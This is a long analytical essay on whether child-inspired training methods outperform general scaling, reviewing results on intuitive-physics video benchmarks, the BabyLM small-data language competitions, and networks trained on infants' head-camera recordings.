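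Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Their conclusion is convincing for simple scenes. IntPhys films come in sets of four, with one or two objects before a screen goes up and one or two after it comes down. Each ending is possible after one beginning and impossible after the other, and together the possible films contain the same frames as the impossible ones. A system that reacted only to a certain ending would score 50%, whereas V-JEPA scored 98%. V-JEPA also follows Sutton's advice closely, since it acquired its intuitive physics through a training method that people designed.

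### Harder scenes

Four months later Meta published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses realistic scenes with shadows, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its 1,416 videos test whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their shape, move continuously and not pass through each other.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
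| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, a video predictor from Nvidia | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

Almost all of V-JEPA's advantage disappeared, and training on much more data has not restored it. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with models trained on very different amounts of video. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52%. A smaller model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and one trained on footage from children's head cameras scored 50%.

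This looks like a plateau in a general method rather than a hand-built one, since a more than 10,000-fold increase in video made no visible difference. But it is too early to attribute the plateau to missing core knowledge, because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time and the clips in IntPhys 2 last about ten seconds. A system that no longer has the start of a scene in memory can't detect that an object is missing, even if it has the right knowledge of objects. A longer memory requires more computation, which Sutton expects to become cheaper.

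Results from 2026 are somewhat better when, instead of measuring surprise, researchers train a small classifier to separate possible from impossible events using a network's internal representations. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), classifiers trained on V-JEPA 2, other video encoders and video generators all scored between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% for V-JEPA 2 with a classifier that combines information across time. VideoMAE, which learns by filling in pixels, reached 76%, so predicting in a learned representation may matter less than Garrido and colleagues thought. But these classifiers learn from labelled examples of impossible events, which infants never get.

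*Time-JEPA* (2026) could not reproduce V-JEPA's early success on GRASP. It reports a score of 50.7% for the original model under its own testing procedure, compared with the 66% that Garrido and colleagues reported. Garrido and colleagues had chosen the length of past video that worked best for each property, which may explain part of the difference. Further training on video raised the score to 55.6%, and adding physical measurements recorded over time raised it to 57.8%.

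### What prediction error measures

Surprise itself may be a poor measure. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball either stopped at platform height, which is impossible over a gap, or kept falling, which is impossible through a solid platform.

V-JEPA 2's error depended on how the ball moved. In both settings, its average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was physically possible. When Hristov and colleagues set a single threshold for calling an event impossible, the system wrongly flagged about 69% of the normal videos. The Machine Common Sense systems had also raised too many false alarms.

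Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether a model's prediction error rises at the place and time of the violation. They tested a small V-JEPA model, partway through training, on 150 pairs of videos from the test DeepMind published with PLATO. For 43 pairs (28.7%), the error over the whole video and the error at the violation gave different answers. In 19 of these, the model got the right answer only when Xu and Cai counted the error elsewhere in the scene. The two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs by the end of training, but they had also agreed on about 89% before training, so agreement alone is weak evidence of understanding.

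A low score on IntPhys 2 may therefore underestimate what a network has learned, and a high score on a less carefully balanced test may overestimate it. Psychologists have spent decades designing controls for the same problem with infants, who may look longer at something merely because it is more interesting.

The evidence for the bitter lesson is mixed so far. Built-in objects gave PLATO an early advantage, but V-JEPA's results show that simple scenes don't require them. On realistic scenes, general methods still perform far below people, and none of the eight systems that Bordes and colleagues tested had objects built in. Finding out whether PLATO's advantage lasts would require training a similar design, with a learned system to find the objects, on the same videos and with the same compute as V-JEPA 2.

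### Scaling up and growing up

Luo and colleagues accept that scaling has worked but think it misses how children develop, with complex abilities building on simpler ones. A toddler who learns that other people see things from a different place can later work out what those people believe. Language models train on physics papers and nursery rhymes together, so they may acquire advanced skills without the simpler ones. They contrast this "scaling up" with "growing up", a phrase they trace to Tenenbaum's talks. They think this difference explains why models fail at things people find easy and why small changes to a problem can ruin their performance.

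The main evidence is a set of tests of twelve abilities, adapted from experiments with children. One is Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child looks at a model landscape and picks the picture that shows what a doll on the other side would see. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, came close to people at understanding intentions, which children taking these tests can do at six or seven at the earliest. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from another position, which children can do at three. Larger models did no better than smaller ones at taking another's perspective.

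This result is awkward both for scaling and for the developmental theory that later skills build on earlier ones. If understanding intentions depends on taking another's perspective, a model that fails at perspective-taking should also fail at understanding intentions. Luo and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's success was shallow, but they acknowledge that a machine might reach the later skill by a different route. Deciding between these explanations would require testing whether the models that lack the early skill are the ones whose later skill fails when the problem changes.

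GPT-4o is also old, so its failures are a poor guide to current models. A broader test from November 2026, *WorldLeague*, suggests that physical tasks are still hard. It scored models on 60 tasks that require acting in a physical setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 28.6 out of 100, with full marks on 13 tasks and zero on 35. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 20.1, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, averaged 6.3. Stronger general models did better here, unlike in the perspective-taking tests, but comparing different companies' products can't isolate the effect of scale. The test also doesn't show whether the failures come from missing core knowledge or from trouble with planning and control.

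Luo and colleagues want to use a physics simulator to generate huge numbers of variations on children's experiments, with different mountains, dolls and viewpoints, and train models on them. They do not ask engineers to hardwire anything. Sutton's argument is much weaker against this than against Tenenbaum's engine, because models would learn the knowledge from data, and the amount of data could grow with compute.

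A model trained on a million three-mountain tasks may learn shortcuts that work only on those tasks. Luo and colleagues hope that varying the scenes will prevent this, but testing the model on new mountain scenes is a weak check. It would be better to leave some kinds of experiment out of training and test the model on those, and to see whether training on dolls and mountains helps a robot hand a tool to someone across a table.

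## Language models on a child's budget of words

Language allows a cleaner comparison between children and machines than physics does, because researchers can count the words each has received. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 large language model, trained on two trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as much.

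If child-like training methods help anywhere, they should help a model trained on only as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, is the best-controlled test of this idea. The organisers fix the number of training words and score every entry on the same tests, so models trained with a curriculum, a teacher or pictures can be compared directly with models trained without them.

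### The words and the test

Children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million for the main track, Strict. A second track, Strict-Small, allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

The official collection of text is only partly child-like. In 2023, film subtitles made up 31% of it and child-directed speech (adults' speech to young children) only 5%. The share of child-directed speech rose to 29% by 2025. But teams may now supply their own text, and Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that some of the most successful teams have used less child-directed speech. The 2024 winner mixed the official text in equal parts with educational web pages and a collection of machine-written text, which left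 about 10% child-directed speech. One of the 2025 winners in the 10-million-word track used no child-directed speech.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical respect, for example:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the two sentences. The model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Since the sentences share almost all their words, a model can't succeed just by preferring common words or plausible topics. Individual people agree with the expected answer nearly 90% of the time, and the combined judgement of 20 people agrees 96% of the time.

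### 2023 and 2024: architecture and repetition

Thirteen of the 31 teams in the first round tried a curriculum. They sorted text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard it was for another model to predict, and some enlarged the vocabulary gradually. Most attempts brought no consistent improvement. One team tested many kinds of curriculum against careful baselines and found none that helped consistently, although another entry's curriculum produced a significant gain.

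ELC-BERT won both text-only tracks. It is a modified transformer in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 0.74 overall, while the organisers' best model scored 0.60. Much of the gain came from an older design, LTG-BERT, which combined several technical improvements to the transformer, none of which came from the study of children.

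ELC-BERT also repeated its training text far more than a child's experience repeats, making more than 450 passes through the 100 million words and more than 2,000 through the 10 million.

GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, was trained both to fill in hidden words using the text on either side and to predict the next word from the text before it. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores rose with training compute. No entry in the track for models that learn from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baselines.

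After two rounds, the competition designed around a child's experience had mostly rewarded better general architectures and more compute. This is roughly what we would expect from Sutton's argument, even though the organisers had limited the training data.

### 2025: a limit on repetition

The organisers disliked this outcome because hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and expensive for a small laboratory. From 2025 they counted repeated words too, so a model in the 100-million-word track could train on at most a billion words in total, or ten passes through the full collection.

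Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that new training objectives and architectures again did best. One winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts missing. Another chose which words to hide based on how hard they currently were for the model to predict.

The organisers retrained the older GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline. Its best version scored 63.0 on language tasks in the 100-million-word track, compared with 58.4 for the winning entry. In the 10-million-word track, the winner led by one point, 58.3 to 57.3.

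The link between compute and scores was weaker this time. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship in the two text-only tracks and conclude that compute alone doesn't explain why some methods outperform others. That is a fair conclusion about methods, but it doesn't refute the 2024 result, because the new rule removed the main way teams had been spending extra compute. One would expect a weaker relationship even if repetition works as well as before.

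The 2025 round also added a track for something close to caregiver teaching, in which a model could learn from a larger model's feedback. In the organisers' baseline, a small GPT-2 model wrote continuations of texts, and a version of Llama corrected their grammar, coherence and relevance. The GPT-2 model scored 54.1 on language tasks, while the same architecture trained on plain text scored 55.4. The corrected model did better, 20.4 to 17.1, on measures of human-likeness, which include whether the words a model gives low probability are the ones people take longer to read. The winning entry, whose teacher model graded its stories for coherence, readability and creativity, scored 54.4 and 20.8, only slightly higher than the corrected baseline.

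Feedback therefore made the models somewhat more like people but no better at the tasks. This is weak evidence against the importance of caregivers, because Llama could not point at objects or detect what the learner was looking at, and it had to teach a model that could barely write.

The picture track attracted one entry, which scored below both baselines. Charpentier and colleagues think the image features they supplied may have held such models back, so the low score may be due more to the track's setup than to the use of pictures. The organisers ended both tracks for 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that there were too few entries and that no model taught by feedback had beaten the best text-only models. Teams may still use pictures or a teacher, but they have to compete with everyone else.

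### 2026: rewritten text

On 8 September 2026 Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system, led the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system read the literature, developed methods and ran experiments to improve its model. Its best model scored 42.25 overall, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. That entry's name suggests that it used a curriculum.

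Qiushi Engine's final improvement addressed a problem with ordinary text. A model can often predict the next word from nearby words alone, so it never has to learn to look back for earlier facts, such as that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box. The system hid more of the nearby clues and trained the model on selected words, while keeping its predictions on ordinary text stable. This raised the score from 42.02 to 42.25. The gain is small, but a machine found it by experiment, and Sutton wanted such searches left to machines.

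*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the new track for English, Dutch and Chinese when it was submitted, raising the average score from 38.9 to 50.2. Edman and Fraser attribute about nine of the eleven points to preparing the text differently. Some examples were a single word, such as "Right", so they first joined short fragments into longer passages. They then had a language model shorten the passages and translate them into the other two languages.

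The shortening removed fillers like "uh" and "you know", repetitions and much of the back-and-forth of conversation. This made the text less like what children hear but improved the model's results, though nearly all the gain came on tasks for which the model received further training. On tests without such training, preparing the text raised the English score only from 57.8 to 59.0 and lowered the Dutch score from 59.9 to 56.5.

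This approach also makes it harder to say what the word limit measures. The model that did the rewriting had learned from far more text than any child hears, and some of what it had learned about good prose presumably passed to the small model. The 2024 winner's machine-written text raises the same problem. A competition that limits the number of words but allows large models to write them is a weaker test of how much can be learned from a child's experience.

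Curricula are still used. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a separate contest with 18 teams, lists a small model trained with a curriculum among its top submissions. But the model's rank doesn't show how much the curriculum helped, because the submissions also differ in architecture and training text.

### How a small model beat Llama 2

Warstadt and colleagues reported that the best entries of 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Three years later, Bazin and colleagues concluded that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any grammar test. Both statements are correct, but the first depends on how the organisers combined the scores.

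| Test | Weight | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | Llama 2 | Effect on ELC-BERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP and a supplement | 50% | 0.85 and 0.77 | 0.84 and 0.75 | +0.01 |
| GLUE | 30% | 0.78 | 0.84 | −0.02 |
| MSGS | 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 | +0.04 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.74 | 0.71 | +0.03 |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. MSGS tests which of two rules a model learns when its training examples fit both. For instance, every sentence labelled "yes" might contain both an adjective and the word "the". The tester then presents sentences with only one of the two to see whether the model learned the grammatical rule about adjectives or the superficial one about "the".

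Without MSGS, ELC-BERT would have been slightly behind Llama 2, and the organisers dropped MSGS in later rounds. The GLUE comparison was also uneven, because ELC-BERT received extra training on each task while Llama 2 received only examples in its prompt.

The two models scored almost the same on BLiMP, and both scored below people. This is impressive for the small model, but it also means that BLiMP scores reflect very little of what Llama 2 gained from its trillions of tokens. The organisers had also removed test items containing words that were rare in the 10-million-word collection. BabyLM models lack many abilities that a large model has. For example, Charpentier and colleagues hoped to replace the extra training with simple prompts, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt.

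Physical common sense is another weak point. On the September 2026 leaderboard, the ten models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%.

### Questions that a five-year-old can form

Bazin and colleagues compare the best models from the challenge and related studies. GPT-BERT scores highest on BLiMP, at 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. But BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, and models do much worse on the rarer ones that linguists discuss when they ask how children learn grammar.

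One example is turning a statement into a question. To turn "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's "does" to the front and asks, "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "doesn't", to the front, which gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Both rules give the same result for many everyday sentences, such as "Mary does like her bike," so a learner has to work out the right one from limited evidence.

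Researchers trained a transformer and an older type of network, a recurrent network, on about 10 million words of conversations with children and tested them on such questions. The transformer favored the correct rule in 26% of cases and the recurrent network in 15%. Both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models had mostly learned the simpler rule.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not acquire such rules from what they hear without innate constraints on the grammars they consider. Some researchers think language models have refuted this, because they learn grammar without any built-in knowledge of language. Bazin and colleagues answer that models trained on a realistic amount of text haven't shown that grammar can be learned this way, but that the models' failures don't prove Chomsky right, because another kind of general learner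 might succeed.

In one study, GPT-2 models did about as badly at forming questions after training on 50 million words as after 10 million. Bazin and colleagues take 50 million words to be roughly what a child has heard by age five, when its grammar is close to an adult's. The organisers' estimate would give only 10 to 35 million by that age, which would make the gap between the models and children even larger.

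### Does speech to children teach grammar better?

Parents speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences about things nearby. In the most direct comparison that Bazin and colleagues discuss, a GPT-2 model trained on this speech did no better than one trained on Wikipedia, though it should have if such speech is well suited to learning. Each model trained on 4.3 million words, and both scored 0.61 on BLiMP, a grammar test. Both also scored 0.61 on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children, which should have favoured the model trained on that speech.

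A comparison using PoSH-Bench gave a different result. The benchmark again uses pairs of sentences, but it tests the kind of constructions that Chomsky's argument concerns. Researchers trained GPT-2 models on three amounts of text, either from Wikipedia or from a child-oriented mixture that was 75% transcribed speech.

| Words of training text | Child-oriented mixture | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.65 | 0.49 |
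| 30 million | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 50 million | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The child-oriented mixture led at every size, by 16, 6 and 12 points. This is the best evidence in the competition literature for a child-like ingredient. The advantage didn't clearly fade as the text grew fivefold, though that range is too narrow to establish a lasting gain. The benefit also may not come from speech to children in particular, which made up a falling share of the mixture as the collection grew, from 40% to 18%. Ordinary conversation contains many more questions than an encyclopaedia does, so any large collection of dialogue might work as well.

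Bazin and colleagues describe the effect of child-directed speech as mixed. They suggest that children may be sensitive to features of speech that a text model can't capture, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker. If so, transcripts leave out part of what makes such speech useful to children.

Their results on ordering are similar to those of the earlier curriculum studies. Orders that people design have brought no consistent benefit, but orders based on the model's own responses have had substantial effects. One example is the influence-based method described earlier, which came from the 2025 round. Bazin and colleagues also count hiding the hardest words as a kind of model-driven curriculum.

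### Paying for missing data with compute

Someone who accepts the bitter lesson can reply that compute can solve the shortage of words. BabyLM's first two rounds support this. The 100-million-word tracks limited the text but let teams use as much compute on it as they could. Large developers may eventually be in the same position if compute keeps growing faster than the supply of good text.

The simplest method is to repeat the text. A model learns little from rereading a sentence it has memorised, but if it is trained to predict hidden words, each pass is a slightly different exercise because different words are hidden. This probably explains why ELC-BERT could benefit from so many passes. It processed about as many training examples as BERT, Google's 2018 model, using a text collection about 3% as large.

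A rough measure of the saving is available from the BLiMP scores that Bazin and colleagues collected:

| Model | Words of text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 1 million | 0.59 |
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 0.73 |
| MiniBERTa | 100 million | 0.80 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 0.80 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 0.81 |

ELC-BERT matched an earlier model of the same general type after training on a tenth as much text. It needed less text partly because of its architecture and partly because it made over 2,000 passes through that text, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The two models were also trained on different text.

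The drop in scores since the limit on repetition supports the same conclusion. With 100 million words, the best BLiMP score was 0.86 in 2024, while the diffusion model that won in 2025 scored 0.77. With 10 million words, the best score was 0.81 in 2024, while the ten models in the September 2026 comparison scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The limit probably explains some of the drop, but it may not explain all of it, because the organisers also rewrote their testing software in 2025 and added other tests for teams to aim at.

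Varying the text works better than repeating it. Contextualizer, a model that won a 2023 competition track with looser rules, trained on 100 million words but joined each piece of text to pieces from other contexts in 40 different ways. This produced as many training examples as four billion words would have supplied. The model did better than one trained on the same examples 40 times.

Developers can also use extra compute to train a teacher model without adding any text. In distillation, a student model learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the one word that occurred. Several teams in 2023 trained the teacher on the same small collection as the student, often with good results. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, so that some of their individual mistakes cancel out. It takes several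 times as much compute, but a single student can then learn from the average.

Larger networks are another way to use more compute, but they tend to memorise their data when they have little of it. Regularisation techniques keep a network from fitting its examples too closely. Edman and Fraser tested a model about four times as large as their original, which had an average score of 48.5. The larger model scored 36.2 when the later, task-specific training could change all of its connections freely, and 49.3, slightly better than the original, when a regularisation technique called LoRA limited the changes.

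A recursive transformer runs the same layers several times, so that it does more calculation on each word without having more parameters to memorise with. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses BabyLM to study this because the competition limits the number of training words but not FLOPs.

Models in other fields have also made up for scarce data with more computation. V-JEPA learned intuitive physics from 128 hours of video by going through it about 2,000 times, and the standard network in Brehmer's experiments trained longer on rotated copies of its data. General methods can therefore use computation to achieve some of the sample efficiency that developmental researchers often present as the child's special strength.

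All of these gains in data efficiency were measured on BLiMP or on broad averages. Nobody in this literature has shown that more passes over the data or bigger ensembles teach a model to form questions correctly from 10 million words of speech. If repetition only strengthens the simpler rule that the model already tends to learn, more of it could even make the model worse at forming questions.

### The remaining gap

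The writer Gwern Branwen has asked why we don't train AI like children. Researchers have now tried this with language models. They have put the lessons in order, used parents' words, added pictures and supplied a teacher. Apart from the PoSH-Bench result, these methods have mostly failed to beat a better architecture. Developers of large models have had even less reason to try them, because they could always add more text.

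But none of these models is trained on anything like a child's experience. A child sees the dog while hearing the word, and asks for a biscuit because it wants one, then gets it. Counting only words makes a child's experience look much smaller than it is.

Children may also use far more compute than these models. Choshen and colleagues considered limiting compute in the competition but decided against it, partly because by some estimates BabyLM models are unlikely to exceed the computation available to a child. A rough calculation supports those estimates. The 2025 version of GPT-BERT had about 120 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations at the usual six per parameter per token. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but suppose it does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. A child's brain would then do as much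 computation in about 20 minutes as the model did in its entire training. At a thousandth of that speed, it would take about two weeks.

Only some of this activity involves language. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, children learn from little data but with a great deal of compute, some of which they may use to replay their memories. Warstadt and colleagues mention evidence for such replay in defence of letting models reread their text. If children do use this much compute, their efficiency with words is less of a problem for Sutton's argument than it first appears.

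The other common reply is that children don't start from nothing, since evolution has prepared their brains. This is true, but adding evolution's experience to the child's word count would be misleading. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. That is about the size of 100 million words of plain text, and roughly a ten-thousandth of Llama 2's training text. Most of the genome has nothing to do with language, and it can't contain English, because a baby will learn whatever language the people around it speak. Evolution could have supplied a good inductive bias, perhaps including a preference for the kind of rule that gets Mary's question right.

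Models receive a similar inheritance from their designers. A team may train hundreds of versions before submitting a BabyLM entry, keeping the settings that work, and it starts with architectures that other researchers selected in the same way. The competition doesn't count the words read by the discarded versions. Anyone who counts evolution's trials against the child should also count the designers' trials against the model. Leaving both out of the word count and comparing what each learner does with the words it receives is more useful. Children are still well ahead on that comparison, and their inherited bias may be one reason.

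## Learning to see from a child's-eye camera

BabyLM models learn from text, but a child often hears "ball" while looking at one. Psychologists have recorded what infants see and hear with small head cameras, and other researchers have trained networks on the recordings. In most of these experiments, only the data is child-like and the networks are general, so the results show how much a general method can learn from an infant's experience.

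### One child's words

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

The model has two parts. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike when they didn't. If people keep saying "ball" when a ball is in view, while the rest of the scene varies, the list for the word becomes similar to the lists for frames that show a ball. The model has no built-in assumption that words name objects or that different words have different meanings.

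The test resembles one that psychologists use with infants. The model receives a word and has to choose the matching picture from four, so guessing would score 25%. It scored 61.6% on frames from the same child's recordings. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 26.7%.

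The small gap to CLIP is misleading because the test frames showed scenes familiar from the model's training. On pictures of single objects against a white background, the model scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. The model had mostly learned what things look like in one child's surroundings. It also associated the word "hand" with sand, because people mainly said the word while the child was playing with sand.

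Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire many early words without strong built-in constraints, though such constraints might still help. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise meaningfully. The result on unfamiliar pictures gives only modest support for his claim.

### Vision without built-in objects

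Lake's group had already trained networks on head-camera video without any words. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) used SAYCam, a collection of recordings from three young children. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) reports fuller tests of such networks, some trained on the 472 hours of video from all three children and others on one child's video alone.

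The researchers mainly used Vision Transformers, which at first had no information about which parts of a picture were adjacent. The best training method taught a network to produce similar representations for differently cropped and coloured copies of the same frame. They then fixed the network's connections and trained only a simple readout for each of nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places.

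On average, the networks reached 65% to 70% of the performance of a similar network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million web photographs in 1,000 categories. An untrained network reached 19%. The networks trained on child's-eye video grouped dogs, vehicles and food into broad kinds without labels, but they were worse at separating an object from its background.

Nativist psychologists, who believe that much early knowledge is innate, have proposed built-in constraints on how infants think about objects and categories. Orhan and Lake's results suggest that a learner can acquire much of this knowledge without those constraints. The training video didn't need to come from a child. Networks trained on 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras reached 66%, and those trained on 200 hours of short, varied YouTube clips reached 75%.

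### How many years of video?

The SAYCam recordings amount to about 40 days of waking life, so comparing these networks with a four-year-old is unfair. Nobody had video of a whole childhood to train on, but researchers can extrapolate from smaller amounts.

Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, combined 1,301 hours of long, natural videos, mostly from head cameras. He trained networks on all of it and on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it, and tested them on ImageNet. He then plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the hours and fitted a straight line:

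accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

The estimate is the number of hours at which this line reaches human accuracy. Orhan set human accuracy at 90%, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the first five guesses.

Small changes in the slope, b, greatly change the estimate of how much video is needed, because each step along the scale is a tenfold increase in video. An algorithm called DINO scored 43.7% with all the video, and Orhan estimated that it would need 1.4 billion years of video to reach 90%. That implies a gain of about 4.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so reaching 90% would take ten more such increases. A second algorithm scored almost the same, 42.6%, but its line rose by about 7 points per tenfold increase, which brought the estimate down to 0.9 million years, about 1,500 times less than DINO's. Its line was steeper mainly because it had done worse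 with small amounts of video.

The estimates also depended on the test. These figures are for networks that received 13 labelled pictures per category, as people did in the original human test. With about twice as many pictures, the estimates fell to 2.3 million years and 6,400 years. With all of ImageNet's labels and a simple readout, they fell to 1,000 years and 3.9 years.

| Estimate | What grows in the forecast | Video needed, watched around the clock |
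|---|---|---|
| Orhan, 2021 | Video only | 3.9 years to 1.4 billion years |
| Orhan, 2023 | Video, network size and image resolution | 2.3 years |
| Long and colleagues, 2024 | Video only | More than 1,100 years |

Orhan's second estimate, in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023), came from networks with up to 633 million parameters trained on up to 5,000 hours of video. Orhan predicted that a network with 2.5 billion parameters and sharper images would need 20,000 hours, or about four and a half years of 12-hour days. That network and dataset are each only about four times the largest tested, so this forecast extrapolates much less than the ones from 2021.

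In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) arrived at more than 10 million hours. They point out that Orhan had fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet images before testing it, whereas they trained only a readout. They also used a newer algorithm and only head-camera video.

Sutton's argument fits the 2023 estimate best, because that estimate is based on a network that grows with the data. The performance of a fixed-size network may level off when a larger one's wouldn't, as happened with GEN-0's robot data. But all three studies' estimates depend on a trend continuing, and ImageNet is an odd test of childlike vision, since toddlers can't name all of its categories. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, as examples of how much a forecast can depend on the choice of algorithm and test.

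### Better recordings

BabyView contains 868 hours of video from 31 families, with children aged from about five months to three years. The camera sits on a safety helmet and can capture both an adult's face and whatever the child is holding. The video is sharper and steadier than SAYCam's, so researchers could use it to test whether poor recordings had limited the networks' performance.

Long and colleagues trained DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on SAYCam and got 52.5% on ImageNet. Training on a similar amount of BabyView gave 52.2%. Training on both gave 53.3%, and adding the other half of BabyView left the score unchanged. The same kind of network trained on ImageNet's own photographs scored 77.6%, though it had the advantage of being tested on pictures similar to those it was trained on. This looks like another plateau in a general method, but the network stayed the same size throughout.

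Learning words from BabyView is harder still. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on several collections of similar size. One matched pictures with words, much as Vong's model did, and the other wrote captions. They also measured how well each collection's words matched what was in view, on a scale where 0 means no better than random pairing. Guessing would score 50% on the test.

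| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Matching network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Much of what people say around a child has little to do with what the child is looking at, as *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) had also found. To test whether this mismatch was the problem, Lin and colleagues deliberately gave some of the photographs the wrong captions. The matching network's score fell as the share of wrong captions rose, but was still 61.2% when three-quarters were wrong. A child's recordings are therefore harder to learn from than a photo collection with mostly wrong captions.

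These scores come from different tests than Vong's 61.6%, which they seem to contradict. On his familiar frames, Vong's model went 49% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. It went 13% of the way on the white-background pictures, and Lin's matching network went 7% of the way on its own test of new pictures. Both studies found that networks trained on a child's recordings can apply few of the words they learn to unfamiliar pictures.

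### A model with child-like efficiency

The most impressive results from BabyView concern motion, depth and the outlines of objects. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, describe a network that learns to predict video and some short programs that use its predictions:

1. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the next, taken 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later.
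2. It predicts the rest of the second frame. The few visible patches can't show what everything looks like, so the network has to take appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out what moved.
3. To find an object after training, a program shifts one small patch of the picture, as if that part of the object had moved.
4. The network predicts what else would move, and the program counts everything that moves with the patch as part of the same object.

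Similar programs track motion and judge depth, and none needs labelled examples. After training on the 868 hours of BabyView, the model was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away, given a stereo pair of images. It was competitive with specialised, label-trained systems at tracking motion in real videos. It also rivalled some specialised systems at outlining objects, but not the strongest ones. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

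On a test of brief interactions between a hand and one or two objects, Aw's model scored close to 100% in almost every category. So did V-JEPA 2, the video model described earlier, when it was trained on internet video, but not when it was trained on BabyView. The new design made up for a shortage of data on this test, but V-JEPA 2 did about as well without it when given far more video. Because both scores were so close to the maximum, the test would not have shown any remaining advantage of the new design.

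The other comparisons depend heavily on the programs. When Aw and colleagues replaced the programs with the simple method they used to test rival networks, their model beat V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, the next version of DINO, on motion and depth, but did worse than DINOv3 on outlines. The training task also mattered, since the results were much worse when it hid equal shares of both frames.

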